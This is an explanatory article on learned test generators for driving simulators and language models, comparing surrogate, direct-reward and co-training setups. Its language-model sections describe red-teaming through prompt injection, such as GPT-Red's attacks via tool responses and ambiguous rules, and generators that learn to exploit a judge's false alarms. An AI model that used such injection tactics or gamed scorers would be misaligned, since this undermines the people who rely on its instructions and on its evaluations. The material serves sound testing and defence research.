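# Learned test generators for machine-learning systems: searching for failures online, and what happens when the tests and the system adapt to each other

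## What a learned test generator is, and how far the comparison with GANs holds

A learned test generator is a machine-learning model that produces test inputs for another system and learns from the results of earlier tests to get better at making that system fail. Engineers use these generators to test driver-assistance software, drones and other systems that they can run in simulation. They also use them to test language models, with one model writing prompts meant to draw bad answers out of another. In both settings, there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, and nobody knows beforehand which ones will cause failures.

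Papers on learned test generators often borrow terms from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an image-generation method in which two neural networks train against each other. These terms fit some test generators much better than others, and how well they fit affects what a tester can conclude from the results.

### The parts of a test

Most of the basic terms come from ordinary software testing. *The Integration of Machine Learning into Automated Test Generation* (Fontes and Gay, 2022), a review of 124 publications, describes a test case as an input to a program plus a check on the output. Testers call the check an oracle and a collection of test cases a test suite. In the review's example, a few lines of Java pass a string to a program and compare the result with the same string in capitals. In a hand-written suite, people choose every input and check.

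Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems*, tested the lane-keeping software of a simulated car on roads with no other traffic. This software is the **system under test**, the model or machine whose failures the tester is looking for. Each test is a road. The simulator drives the car along it and records the largest share of the car's body that was outside the lane at any moment. The program that turns a run into such a number, or into a pass or fail, is the **scorer**. In these experiments a score above 0.95 counted as a failure, so nearly the whole car had to leave its lane. A graded score is useful to a learning method because a road that pushes the car halfway out suggests where to look next. Looking at the map helps much less, because two roads that look almost identical scored 0.26 and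 0.99.

The **generator** is whatever produces the roads. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2024) defines it as a function that turns a vector of random noise into a test input. Random testing is also a generator under this definition, although it draws inputs by a fixed rule and doesn't learn.

Random testing still depends on someone's choice of what to randomize, though. A valid road may not cross itself or turn too sharply. Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres got a valid road 0.36% of the time when they picked six random points on the map, and 48% of the time when they picked five random curvature values and had a program draw the road from them. Random testing with curvatures already uses a good deal of knowledge about roads.

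Every run takes time, so testing has a **test budget**, a limit on the number of runs or hours. Here it was two hours, in which random testing tried about 338 roads, or about one every 21 seconds, and found 8.7 failures on average. That is a fairly generous number of runs. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025), the report on a contest in testing self-driving cars, names cost as the greatest limiting factor in simulator-based testing.

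In **online generation**, the generator produces tests in a loop with the system and uses earlier results to decide what to try next. The learning happens between tests. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) describes OGAN, an online generator for machines and controllers that settles the whole input before a run begins. In the car example, this means the shape of the road does not change in response to the car during a run.

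In work on language models, the generator is called the attacker and the system under test is called the defender. The test is a prompt instead of a road, and the scorer is usually another model that judges the answer.

### How a GAN works

In 2014 Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed a way to train a network to produce new samples resembling a given collection, such as images of handwritten digits. It takes two networks. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample G(z). The discriminator D receives a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real collection rather than from G. Their comparison was with counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the other does. The objective is

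min over G, max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a sample from the real collection and E denotes an average. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. Suppose D gives every real sample a probability of 0.9 and every fake 0.1. Then V is about −0.21. If the fakes become so good that D can do no better than one half on everything, V falls to −log 4, about −1.39.

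Training alternates between the two networks. The generator's fakes serve as the discriminator's negative examples, and they become harder to distinguish from real data as training goes on. The discriminator gives the generator a gradient, the direction in which a small change to a fake would make it look more real. The generator never handles the real data directly. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data / (p_data + p_G) at each point, where p_data and p_G are the densities of real and generated samples. Where real samples are three times as dense as fakes, it outputs 0.75, indicating that the generator produces too few samples of that kind. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, remarks that the discriminator is in this sense closer to a teacher than to an adversary.

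He also explains that this is a game rather than an optimisation problem because each network's loss depends on the parameters of both, but each controls only its own, so there is no single quantity to minimise. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve by changing its strategy alone. In the ideal GAN, this occurs when the fakes have exactly the same distribution as the real data. The proof that training reaches this equilibrium assumes that the distributions can be adjusted directly. Real training adjusts network weights instead, so the proof does not apply, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged from the start. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation models, still describes the usual training methods as practical but without a guarantee of global convergence.

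One GAN failure that carries over to testing is **mode collapse**. If the generator trains too long against a fixed discriminator, it may map many different noise values to the same output. A collapsed road generator might produce the same road over and over. Every run would fail, but the tester would find only one fault.

### Three arrangements that share the word "adversarial"

A GAN trains two networks, a generator and a discriminator, and a collection of real examples defines what the generator should produce. A test generator starts without such a collection because the failures, such as roads on which a driving system fails, are what it is searching for. Anyone who already had a set of these roads could use it as the test suite. The system under test also learns in some methods but not in others.

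| Arrangement | Who learns | Signal to the generator | Signal to the other learner | System under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Generator and surrogate | Generator and surrogate | The score that the surrogate predicts | Scores measured in real runs | Frozen |
| (b) Direct reward | Generator only | The score measured in each run | No other learner | Frozen |
| (c) Co-training | Generator and system | Reward when the system fails | Reward when the system copes | Changing |

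A **frozen system** stays the same while the generator learns. A **surrogate** is a model that predicts the scorer's output without running the system.

Porres, Rexha and Lafond believed that *Online GANs for Automatic Performance Testing* (2021) was the first work to use a GAN for automated test generation. They had no existing collection of examples to train the GAN on, so they gave the discriminator a different job. It learns to predict the measured scores of tests that have already been run, which makes it a surrogate for the real system. The generator then learns to produce tests that the surrogate rates highly, without running the real system. The method runs a promising candidate on the real system, adds the measured result to the surrogate's training data, and repeats the process.

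Porres and colleagues still describe the two networks as being in a game, and the description is partly right. If the surrogate overestimates how difficult hairpin bends are for the car, the generator produces more of them, a real run shows that the car handles them well, and the next version of the surrogate corrects the mistake. But the networks' aims are not opposed as they are in a GAN. If the generator produces only roads that throw the car out of its lane, and the surrogate correctly predicts this, both networks achieve their best possible result at once, which a GAN's zero-sum objective rules out. Peltomäki and Porres, who kept the name "discriminator" for OGAN's surrogate, say in a footnote that it does not play the same role as a GAN's discriminator.

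WOGAN, the generator that Peltomäki and colleagues built for the lane-keeping car, is harder to classify because it contains a proper GAN. They switched to a GAN because a generator of the OGAN type can meet its objective by repeating a single good test. In WOGAN, the generator learns to imitate a selection of the roads already run, weighted towards high scores. A second network, the critic, learns to tell the imitations from the selection, and a third acts as the surrogate. The generator and critic form a real two-player game, but both belong to the tester, and the software driving the car does not change during testing.

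**Direct reward.** The generator can also be trained without a surrogate, with a reward based on the measured result of each run. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took simulated humanoid robots that others had already trained to play simple contests, froze their policies, and trained a new opponent for each, rewarding it for winning.

Gleave and colleagues first model the setting as a two-player game, in which the next state depends on the current state and both players' actions. Once the victim's policy is fixed, its action is a draw from a distribution that depends on the state. The game then reduces to a single-player decision problem in which the victim's behaviour is part of the environment's transition rules. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) makes the same reduction for driving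 policies with fixed weights, and *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes it for attacks that disturb a trained agent step by step. For a road generator that trains on measured scores, a car with a fixed policy is likewise part of the environment, as is the friction of its tyres.

The robot opponents' learned behavior fits this reading. In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. The trained blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of rounds, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It had trained for less than 3% as long as the runner. When the experimenters hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time. The blocker had won by finding postures that disrupted this particular runner rather than by blocking well, which made it a very good test of that runner.

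In **co-training**, the system under test also learns, either at the same time as the generator or in turns with it. For example, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train one language model both to write attacks and to answer them, under a min-max objective with opposite rewards for the two roles. In the lane-keeping example, co-training would mean retraining the software on the roads where it failed while the generator keeps looking for new ones. Each side's results then depend on parameters that the other side controls, which is Goodfellow's condition for a game. Co-training is the only one of the three arrangements that is a game between the tests and the system, and it has the problems of games, such as the two sides adapting to each other in cycles.

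Even when a car and its tests are trained together, the process differs from training a GAN in two ways. There is no set of real examples to determine what the training should converge to. And people who train a GAN usually want the generator and discard the discriminator, whereas people who co-train a car and its tests mainly want to improve the car.

### Three questions for any learned generator

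When the system is frozen, the obvious question is whether the generator finds more failures than simpler tests would. Random roads already cause some failures, and learning takes time. In the same two hours, WOGAN ran about 254 roads and random testing ran 338, so a larger share of WOGAN's roads must cause failures for it to find as many. Counting failures is also not enough, because a generator can easily produce near-copies of the same failure. *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022) describes an entry to a contest that compared tools on efficiency, effectiveness and the diversity of the failures they found.

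Random testing found 8.7 failures in 338 roads, or about 2.6%, which estimates how often the car fails on roads drawn by that rule. A learned generator steers towards failures, so its percentage depends on both the generator and the car. Neither percentage measures how often the car would leave its lane on the roads people drive. That rate depends on the **use distribution**, which is the inputs the system receives in real use and how often it receives them. Finding no failures is also only weak evidence that the system has no faults because, as Peltomäki and Porres point out, this kind of search can prove that a fault exists by producing an example but can always miss one.

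The hardest question is whether the generator keeps finding faults once the system has trained on them. A falling failure count may mean that the system has improved, or only that it has learned to handle this generator. Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against the opponent that had beaten it, and the victim then held up well against that opponent. But when they ran the same attack method again from the start, it produced a new opponent that beat the retrained victim with a different tactic, physically obstructing it.

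## Deciding what counts as a failure

Whether a generator beats random testing, or keeps finding faults after the system is retrained, depends on what the scorer counts as a failure. Random tests trigger the scorer's mistakes only by chance. But a learned generator earns the same reward for a false alarm as for a real failure, so training moves it towards false alarms if they are easier to cause. A tester therefore has to decide how to score failures before training anything.

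A scorer can be a formula applied to measurements, a short program that checks an output, or a language model that judges an answer. Formulas and programs give the same verdict every time, but they can leave out part of what people meant. A language model can judge what is hard to write down as rules, but some of its verdicts are wrong.

### Measuring how close a run came to failing

Peltomäki and Porres write the requirements for OGAN in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. One of their examples is that a speed stays below 120 for the first 20 units of time. To give the generator a graded score, they compute a **robustness value**, which for this requirement is

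ρ = min over t from 0 to 20 of (120 − speed(t))

ρ is the smallest value of the limit minus the speed at any moment in the run. With a limit of 120, a run whose speed peaks at 110 has a ρ of 10 and meets the requirement, while a run that peaks at 125 has a ρ of −5 and fails. At a peak of exactly 120, ρ is 0, which they also count as a failure because the slightest increase would push the speed over the limit. The name comes from a guarantee that small enough changes in speed won't change the verdict. When ρ is 10, the speed at every moment could shift by any amount below 10 and the run would still meet the requirement.

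Longer requirements combine these values by rules. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over time, as above, and "at some point" takes the maximum.

OGAN's networks work with scores between 0 and 1, so the method sets negative values to 0 and divides positive ones by the largest value they could reach. If the speed cannot go below 0, the largest possible gap is 120, and the run that peaked at 110 scores 10/120, or about 0.08. The run that peaked at 125 scores 0, as would a run that peaked at 180, so the scores do not steer the generator toward serious violations over slight ones.

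The division can go wrong when a requirement mixes units. Peltomäki and Porres give the example of requiring that either the speed stays below 50 for the first 10 units of time, or the engine exceeds 2,700 revolutions per minute at some point in the first 30. Suppose the speed never passes 5 and the engine peaks at 1,000. The speed part has a value of 45, the engine part has −1,700, and "or" takes the larger, 45. Dividing by 2,100, the largest value that any part of the formula can reach, gives 0.02. That looks like a near-failure even though the speed is far below its limit, and a generator trained on this score would use up its tests on slow, harmless runs. Peltomäki and Porres instead divide by the largest value that the deciding part can reach, here 50, which gives 0.9.

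Even a correctly scaled score measures only what the formula specifies. A run that reaches 125 for an instant and one that stays at 125 throughout both have a robustness of −5, because the minimum does not depend on duration. If duration matters, someone has to write it into the requirement.

### Checks written as code

A program can also easily check some requirements on language models, such as whether an answer contains a secret number or follows a required format. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) used such checks for a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. Many of the model's attacks are prompt injections, text meant to make another model ignore the instructions it should follow. In the simplest tests, the defending model has a high-priority instruction, the attacker writes a lower-priority message, and a program checks whether the defender's answer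 breaks the instruction.

One of the attacks in the paper shows how such a check can fail. The defender's instructions banned Unicode emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the check reports an answer in Chinese characters as a violation. Most people would probably read the rule as a ban on emojis and similar signs and accept the answer. Wallace and colleagues describe ambiguous edge cases like this as common tricks of their attacker models. A defender trained on such verdicts could learn to stop answering in Chinese, which would make it worse without making it safer.

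### A language model as judge

No short program can check whether an answer gives real help with a crime. For requests that seek such help, Wallace and colleagues used rubrics to score how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful one. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. Like a robustness value, the score gives the attacker partial credit, but it depends on someone or something reading the answer correctly.

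When real failures are rare, even a judge with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 tests on a system that fails 0.1% of them, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable answers. There are 10 real failures, and the other 9,990 answers produce about 200 false alarms. Even if the judge catches every real failure, its precision, the share of flagged answers that are real failures, is only about 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

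With random tests, people can read the 210 flagged answers and throw out the false alarms. A generator trained on the same verdicts gets about 95% of its rewards from false alarms, and training makes the problem worse because a judge's errors tend to cluster in certain kinds of answer. If the judge wrongly flags half of all summaries of crime news, a generator that learned to request them would show a 50% success rate without causing one real failure. The 2% error rate measured on the original tests would no longer apply to the generator's tests. A generator also gets no reward for a kind of failure that the judge misses, so it will tend to stop producing tests that cause it.

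Repeated attempts add more false alarms. Researchers often define the attack success rate as the share of goals for which the judge flags at least one answer. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers and its errors are independent, 100 attempts at a goal on which the system never truly fails have an 87% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98^100).

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of language models as judges of attacks, adjusted success rates of this kind for the judge's precision. The rates dropped significantly for several attack methods, and the study concludes that reported improvements in attacks or defences may often come from the judge's mistakes. It proposes collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If half of all flagged answers are real and the errors are independent, four flagged answers give a 94% chance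 that at least one is real. If only one in 21 is real, it takes about 57 flagged answers to reach the same chance. Independence is doubtful for a learned generator, though, because all of its flagged answers may rely on one trick that fools the judge. Re-scoring the answers with a different judge can help.

False alarms also make up a larger share of the recorded failures as a system improves. Wallace and colleagues replayed a collection of human-written prompt injections against GPT-5.6, a model trained to resist such attacks. The scorer recorded only one successful attack, and human inspection showed that this was a scoring mistake.

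### Keeping the tests fair

A test that produces a genuine bad result is still useless if no system could have done better. For example, an attacker that could rewrite everything a defender reads would always win. Testers therefore need **validity rules**, which limit what the generator may change and define what counts as a proper test.

For prompt injections against agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), Wallace and colleagues let the attacker change either a single tool response, such as one web search result or the body of one email, or a few unprotected files. The attacker cannot change the user's instruction files. In some tests, the altered text must also match the tool's usual format or stay within a length limit. Programs and language models check that attacks follow these rules, and an invalid attack earns zero reward however the defender reacts.

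The defender's original task must also remain possible. In some of these tests, the attacker replaces a document with an image, and the image must keep the facts and figures the defender needs to answer the user. Otherwise, the defender could miss the reward for completing the task just because the attacker had removed the answer.

Two other rules apply to attempts to get disallowed help. The first rejects attacks that already contain the disallowed material and merely ask for something like a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new. The second rejects attacks that do not resemble a plausible conversation. Each of these checks is itself a scorer, and a generator can learn to exploit its gaps. Wallace and colleagues found their checks of the attacker's limits highly effective, but their assessment was qualitative and gives no error rate.

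It is safer to make invalid tests impossible where the input allows it. OGAN's generator outputs numbers between −1 and 1, and a fixed formula converts each one to the permitted range, for example 0 to 100 for a car's throttle. Every throttle setting is then within range, so the generator has no rule to exploit. Roads drawn from curvature values still need a separate validity check.

### Tests for code need an expected output

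In the tests described so far, the generator supplies only an input. A unit test, which checks a small piece of a program, also needs an expected output. To test a sorting function, the generator might write the input 3, 1, 2 and the expected output 1, 2, 3. If it writes 1, 3, 2 instead, a correct program will fail. Because the generator writes part of its own scorer, it can produce failures by getting the expected output wrong.

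*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 sources, examines where expected outputs come from. Running a trusted reference program gives a correct output as long as the reference is right. Running the program under test shows only what that program does. If a function should leave the original list unchanged but sorts it in place, a test copied from its behaviour will treat the fault as correct. Tests can also be too strict. If the requirement does not specify the order of two items with equal keys, a test that requires one order will reject a correct program that returns the other.

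Crashes are easier to score because they need no expected output. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes ACE, a system in which one model writes programs and another writes inputs intended to crash them. Training favours inputs that crash some of the candidate programs while others still run. This condition also helps screen out invalid inputs, since an input that crashes every program may itself be invalid. But many faulty programs return the wrong answer without crashing, and finding those faults requires an expected output.

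UTGen, the method in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025), trains a model on prepared examples of good tests. To make these examples, a language model writes two corrupted versions of a program and tries to find inputs that expose the corruption. When UTGen writes a new test, it samples the expected output several times and takes a vote. Voting removes occasional errors but cannot correct a misunderstanding that most samples share.

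### ATGen and harder bugs

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the prepared examples with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its outputs earn. The generator reads a problem description and a faulty program, then writes an input and an expected output. The test earns one reward if the expected output matches what a reference solution produces on the same input. It earns a second if the expected output is correct and the faulty program either crashes or gives a different output. Without the correctness condition, the generator could earn this second reward by writing a wrong expected output. A third reward is for using the required format, and all three have equal weight.

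In one experiment, Li and colleagues found a trade-off between exposing bugs and predicting correct outputs. When they rewarded inputs that could expose the bug even if the expected output was wrong, the generator produced such inputs 62.56% of the time, but only 44.67% of its expected outputs were correct. When they rewarded only tests that were correct and exposed the bug, 47.53% of inputs could expose the bug and 67.72% of expected outputs were correct. The share of tests that did both stayed near 30% under either reward. They explain that inputs that expose bugs are often corner cases, for which the right output is harder to work out.

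Li and colleagues then tried giving the generator harder bugs as it improved. They had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, write many solutions to the same problem, and looked for one that passed the generator's current test but failed a suite of human-written tests. Such a program is certainly wrong, and the generator's test missed the bug, so they added the program to the training data. In the "adaptive" version, they did this only when the generator could already expose the bug in the existing program. They could have asked GPT-4o-mini for deliberately evasive bugs, which would have been cheaper, but they worried that the generator would learn to find artificial bugs and miss natural ones.

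They describe this as an adversarial loop, although GPT-4o-mini does not learn. The bugs get harder because the method selects them differently, so the loop involves less adaptation than co-training.

The main comparison used 911 faulty programs. In the results below, a test succeeds if its expected output is correct and the faulty program fails it. The results for ATGen and UTGen are for their 7-billion-parameter versions.

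| Test writer | Correct expected output | Successful tests | Successful tests, hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no extra training | 26.56% | 14.37% | 7.56% |
| UTGen | 31.83% | 16.24% | 8.55% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.16% | 23.38% | 20.06% |
| ATGen without harder bugs | 71.56% | 34.02% | 18.42% |
| ATGen, adaptive version | 74.42% | 36.99% | 21.05% |

Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning with a reference solution. Adding harder bugs raised the success rate by about three percentage points. On the hardest third of programs (about 304), this meant about eight more successful tests, and ATGen produced only about three more than GPT-4-turbo. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the loop overcomes a limit set by fixed training data. The comparison with GPT-4-turbo is a little unfair to ATGen because Li and colleagues ranked difficulty by how often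 ATGen's starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, failed to expose each bug. However, GPT-4-turbo is now several generations old.

Searching longer for harder bugs did not help much either. With a limit of 30 attempts instead of 10, the share of training programs that were new and harder rose from 17.1% to 23.7%, but the share of correct expected outputs fell from 74.09% to 70.69%.

The tests were still useful for choosing between programs. When 10 ATGen tests per problem were used to pick the best of several candidate solutions, the chosen program was correct 35.00% of the time, compared with 30.67% for UTGen's tests and 38.33% for human experts' tests. A separate set of trusted tests determined which programs were correct, so errors in ATGen's own expected outputs could not have raised its score.

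### One model for both the code and the tests

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CURE, a method that needs no reference solutions. One language model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem, and every program runs against every test. CURE does need some human-written tests, and it treats a program as correct if it passes all of them.

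Each generated test is scored against 16 programs, some correct and some wrong. If all the correct programs pass the test, it earns one point for each wrong program that fails. If any correct program fails, the test loses one point for each wrong program that passes. A trivial test that every program passes earns nothing. Wang and colleagues compared this with a simpler reward for any test that all the correct programs passed, including trivial ones. Under the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones. With the full reward, these figures fell to 36.5% and 9.1%.

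Their reward comes from asking when a vote among tests will favour a correct program over a wrong one. Let u be the share of generated tests that are correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong test. A correct program passes exactly the correct tests, so it passes a share u. A wrong program passes a share ua + (1 − u)b. The correct program's advantage per test is the difference:

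μ = u(1 − a) − (1 − u)b

If μ is positive, enough tests will almost always put the correct program ahead. If it is negative, adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to win.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on five sets of programming problems. On average, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 5.3. When a model selected whichever of its 16 programs passed the most of its own 16 tests, the selected program was correct 9.0 points more often than before training. This gain is better evidence of good tests than the rise in the share of correct tests, because a model can also raise that share by writing easier tests.

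*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, a full form of co-training in which two separate models take turns learning. The test generator earns rewards for exposing faults in the code generator's programs, and the code generator earns rewards for passing the tests. Lee and colleagues report that after this training, Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrote better tests than GPT-4.1, and that its tests gave verdicts close to those of trusted tests.

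All of this involves running many programs. *RM-RF* (2026) offers a surrogate model that predicts the quality of a code test without running it.

A test generator that needs only a problem description once trained may still have relied on reference solutions or human-written tests during training. ATGen used reference solutions to check expected outputs and human-written tests to confirm that programs were faulty. CURE used human-written tests to decide which programs were correct. Liang and colleagues argue that if a generator's training rewards required a reference program, calling it "code-free" because it now works without one would leave out an important dependency.

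The outside help matters most when one model writes both the code and the tests. If the model misreads "at least five" as "more than five", it may write a program with that error and a test that expects the same wrong output. The program then passes the test, which looks like evidence that both are right. Shared errors like this raise b in the formula above. If 30% of the tests are correct and the other rates are those that Wang and colleagues measured with their full reward, μ is about 0.13. If shared errors raised b from 9.1% to 30%, μ would drop to about −0.02, and the vote would favour wrong programs.

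CURE limits this problem by rewarding programs only for passing human-written tests, so a program gets no reward for agreeing with the model's own mistaken tests. Tests from a small CURE-trained model also worked on programs written by GPT-4o-mini. Using them to choose among those programs gave results 5.5 percentage points better on average than using GPT-4o-mini's own tests.

UTRL and *Code-A1* (2026) use separate models to write code and tests, so neither model can earn rewards by writing easy tests for its own code. The two models may still misread a problem in the same way, especially if they learned from similar data. Wang and colleagues suggest extending CURE to training without any labelled data. There is some support for this idea, because tests from a CURE-trained model worked about as well as human-written ones for training another model to program. But the CURE-trained model had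 itself learned from human-written tests. Without them, a program and a test that shared the same error could both earn full rewards.

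## Training a generator when each test run is expensive

CURE can do 256 runs for each programming problem because short programs finish quickly. Simulated driving is much slower. Peltomäki and Porres needed 30 to 40 seconds for a typical run of the lane-keeping car, so 256 runs would take between two and three hours. A generator that learned only from measured scores would then have just 256 numbers to learn from.

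A surrogate makes each run more useful because it can predict the scores of further tests in a tiny fraction of a second. OGAN trains its generator on thousands of these predictions between consecutive real runs. WOGAN uses these predictions to choose which of its generator's tests to run.

Both methods treat the system as a frozen black box that always gives the same result for the same input. The tester supplies a requirement, a permitted range for each input and a budget of test runs. Peltomäki and Porres used budgets of 300 or 1,500 runs in their experiments with OGAN.

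### One round of OGAN

One of their test systems is a simulated car with an automatic transmission. Each test lasts 30 units of time and sets the throttle and brake every five units, so six throttle values and six brake values define it. Suppose the requirement is that the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 units, and the budget is 300 runs.

OGAN uses random settings for the first 75 runs. It initially trains its surrogate on the resulting robustness values, which are scaled so that 0 means failure.

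The surrogate is a small neural network that takes the 12 settings and predicts the robustness value. Its training penalises errors near the ends of the scale far more than errors in the middle. The penalty for predicting 0.04 when a test scored 0 is about a hundred times the penalty for predicting 0.54 when a test scored 0.50. Peltomäki and Porres chose this penalty because the surrogate mainly has to tell low values from high ones.

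Next comes the generator, a second network that turns 20 random numbers into 12 settings. Training adjusts it to reduce

(1/n) · Σ L(D(G(z)), 0)

where z is one of n sets of random numbers, G(z) is the test that the generator makes from it, D is the surrogate's prediction for that test, and L is the penalty for the gap between the prediction and 0. In other words, training pushes the generator towards tests that the surrogate expects to fail. The surrogate's own weights stay fixed during this step. Because the surrogate is a neural network, the training program can calculate how its prediction would change if the third throttle value were slightly higher, and it adjusts the generator accordingly. The simulator gives no such information. The generator trains on 375 batches of 32 tests, so each real run follows 12,000 predictions.

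OGAN then has to pick one test to run. It draws a candidate from the generator and compares the surrogate's prediction with a threshold, which rises with every draw. After k draws the threshold is

1 − α^k

With α at 0.95, the value Peltomäki and Porres used, the threshold is 0.05 after one draw, about 0.23 after five, 0.40 after ten and 0.64 after twenty. OGAN keeps the best candidate so far and accepts it as soon as its prediction is no higher than the threshold. If the third candidate has a prediction of 0.30 and no other candidate has a lower one, OGAN accepts it after the seventh draw, when the threshold reaches about 0.302. If the first candidate had a prediction of 0.03, OGAN would run it in the simulator without drawing another.

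A fixed threshold would be hard to choose. OGAN might draw forever if the threshold were too strict, because some surrogates never predict anything close to 0. With too loose a threshold, OGAN would waste real runs on mediocre tests when a few more draws, which take almost no compute, could have found a better one.

Finally, OGAN runs the chosen test on the real system and adds the result to the surrogate's training data. It discards both networks, trains new ones on the enlarged data and repeats the process until it finds a failure or uses up the budget.

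A surrogate can also work without a generator, by scoring random candidates and selecting the best for a real run. Porres and colleagues compared this with using a generator on a small computer board with 479,600 possible configurations, looking for those that drew at least 6 watts. Scoring random candidates in batches of 32,000 took about 143,000 candidates for each real run, compared with about 2.5 with a generator. Scoring takes little compute, so the extra candidates hardly matter on a board with six settings. But in a much larger input space, even a huge random batch may contain nothing near a failure.

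### Why the surrogate can be inaccurate and still useful

Tests from the generator are also good training data for the surrogate, because running them exposes its mistakes in the regions the generator is searching. A random test might fall in a region that is irrelevant to the search.

Peltomäki and Porres checked this with a version of OGAN whose surrogate learned only from random tests. For every generated test, they gave this version an extra random run that did not count against the budget. One requirement could be broken only by keeping the car's speed in a narrow band, between 50 and 60, all the way from time 10 to time 30. Normal OGAN broke it in 48% of repetitions, and the version trained on random tests broke it in 4%.

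On the speed limit of 120, however, the random version did slightly better, with 90% against 82%, a gap that could easily be chance. When the random tests came from a method that spreads them more evenly over the input space, the gap grew to 90% against 70%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Peltomäki and Porres conclude that learning from generated tests is a good design choice without apparent drawbacks, which seems a little too strong given this result.

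The surrogates were not very accurate. On test inputs chosen to cover the whole range of scores, the average error was 0.13 for the speed limit and close to 0.3 for several other requirements on the same car. Many surrogates also predicted scores in a much narrower range than the real ones. This did little harm, because the search works as long as the lowest predictions fall where the real scores are low. If a surrogate's predictions run from 0.3 to 0.6 when the real scores run from 0 to 1, the rising threshold still accepts the candidates with the lowest predictions.

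A surrogate like this predicts only a score for one requirement, so it can't help find failures of other requirements. Some newer methods model the system itself. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) learns from experiments how the system's state changes over time, turns this into a symbolic model, and calculates inputs that steer the model towards a violation. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) builds a reduced version of a vehicle for a particular safety property. In its example, a parachute must open within a set time if the battery is low during flight, and the search varies quantities such as the starting altitude and battery level. Violations found on any of these models need to be confirmed by a run on the real system, because the model may be wrong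 at that point.

Training networks also takes time. On the transmission, OGAN spent about 1.2 seconds training for each test and 0.7 seconds running it, so a tester who cares only about time might do better with a simpler method on a system that fast. If each run took 30 seconds, the same training would add little to the total time.

### WOGAN: sampling from all the failures

An engineer may not learn much about the cause from one failing input, but with failures on ten different roads, the engineer can look for what the roads have in common. WOGAN is therefore more ambitious than OGAN and aims to train a generator that samples evenly from all the failing inputs. Testers can keep such a generator and draw new tests from it later, for example when they move from a simulator to a physical car. They can also retrain it after a small change to the system.

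Peltomäki and Porres break this aim into two criteria. The tests must have low robustness values, and they must be spread over the whole set of inputs with such values. A generator that produces the same failing road every time meets the first criterion but not the second. OGAN's long training against one surrogate makes its tests quite similar, which is not a problem when the tester wants a single failure.

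The second criterion is difficult to check because nobody has mapped the set that the generator should sample evenly. Running an input is enough to confirm that it fails, but Peltomäki and Porres have to assess even sampling indirectly, for example by counting the distinct groups that the generated tests fall into.

To train for variety, WOGAN uses a GAN based on the **Wasserstein distance**, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose a single number from 0 to 10 describes each road, and half of the failing roads are at 2 and half are at 8. If a generator always produces 2, half of its output would have to move 6 units, so the distance is 3. If it produces 2 for 80% of its roads and 8 for the rest, 30% would have to move and the distance is 1.8. An even split gives 0. The distance falls steadily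 as the generator covers more of the failures, so training rewards partial progress.

Finding the cheapest way to move everything is impractical for a neural network with many inputs, so training uses an equivalent formula:

W = max over f of (average of f over the target inputs − average of f over the generated inputs)

Here f gives every input a score, and the scores of two inputs can differ by at most the distance between the inputs. In the example, the best choice is f(x) = x. The failing roads average 5 and the collapsed generator averages 2, so the difference is again 3. The critic, the network that learns f, takes five training steps for each step of the generator. The generator then moves towards inputs with higher scores, here away from 2 and towards 8. If it went too far and produced 8 for 70% of its roads, the best f would become −x and training would push the generator back towards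 2. A generator trained this way therefore gains little by repeating one road.

But this needs failing roads to imitate, and at the start WOGAN has only random tests, of which few or none fail. It therefore trains first on the best tests it has, the half with the lowest robustness values. This share shrinks steadily to a tenth as the budget runs out. With 75 random tests and a budget of 300 runs, WOGAN starts with the best 37 or so and finishes with the best 30. It also sorts the eligible tests into ten bands by robustness and draws more often from the lower bands. As the generator produces better tests, they replace worse ones in the training set.

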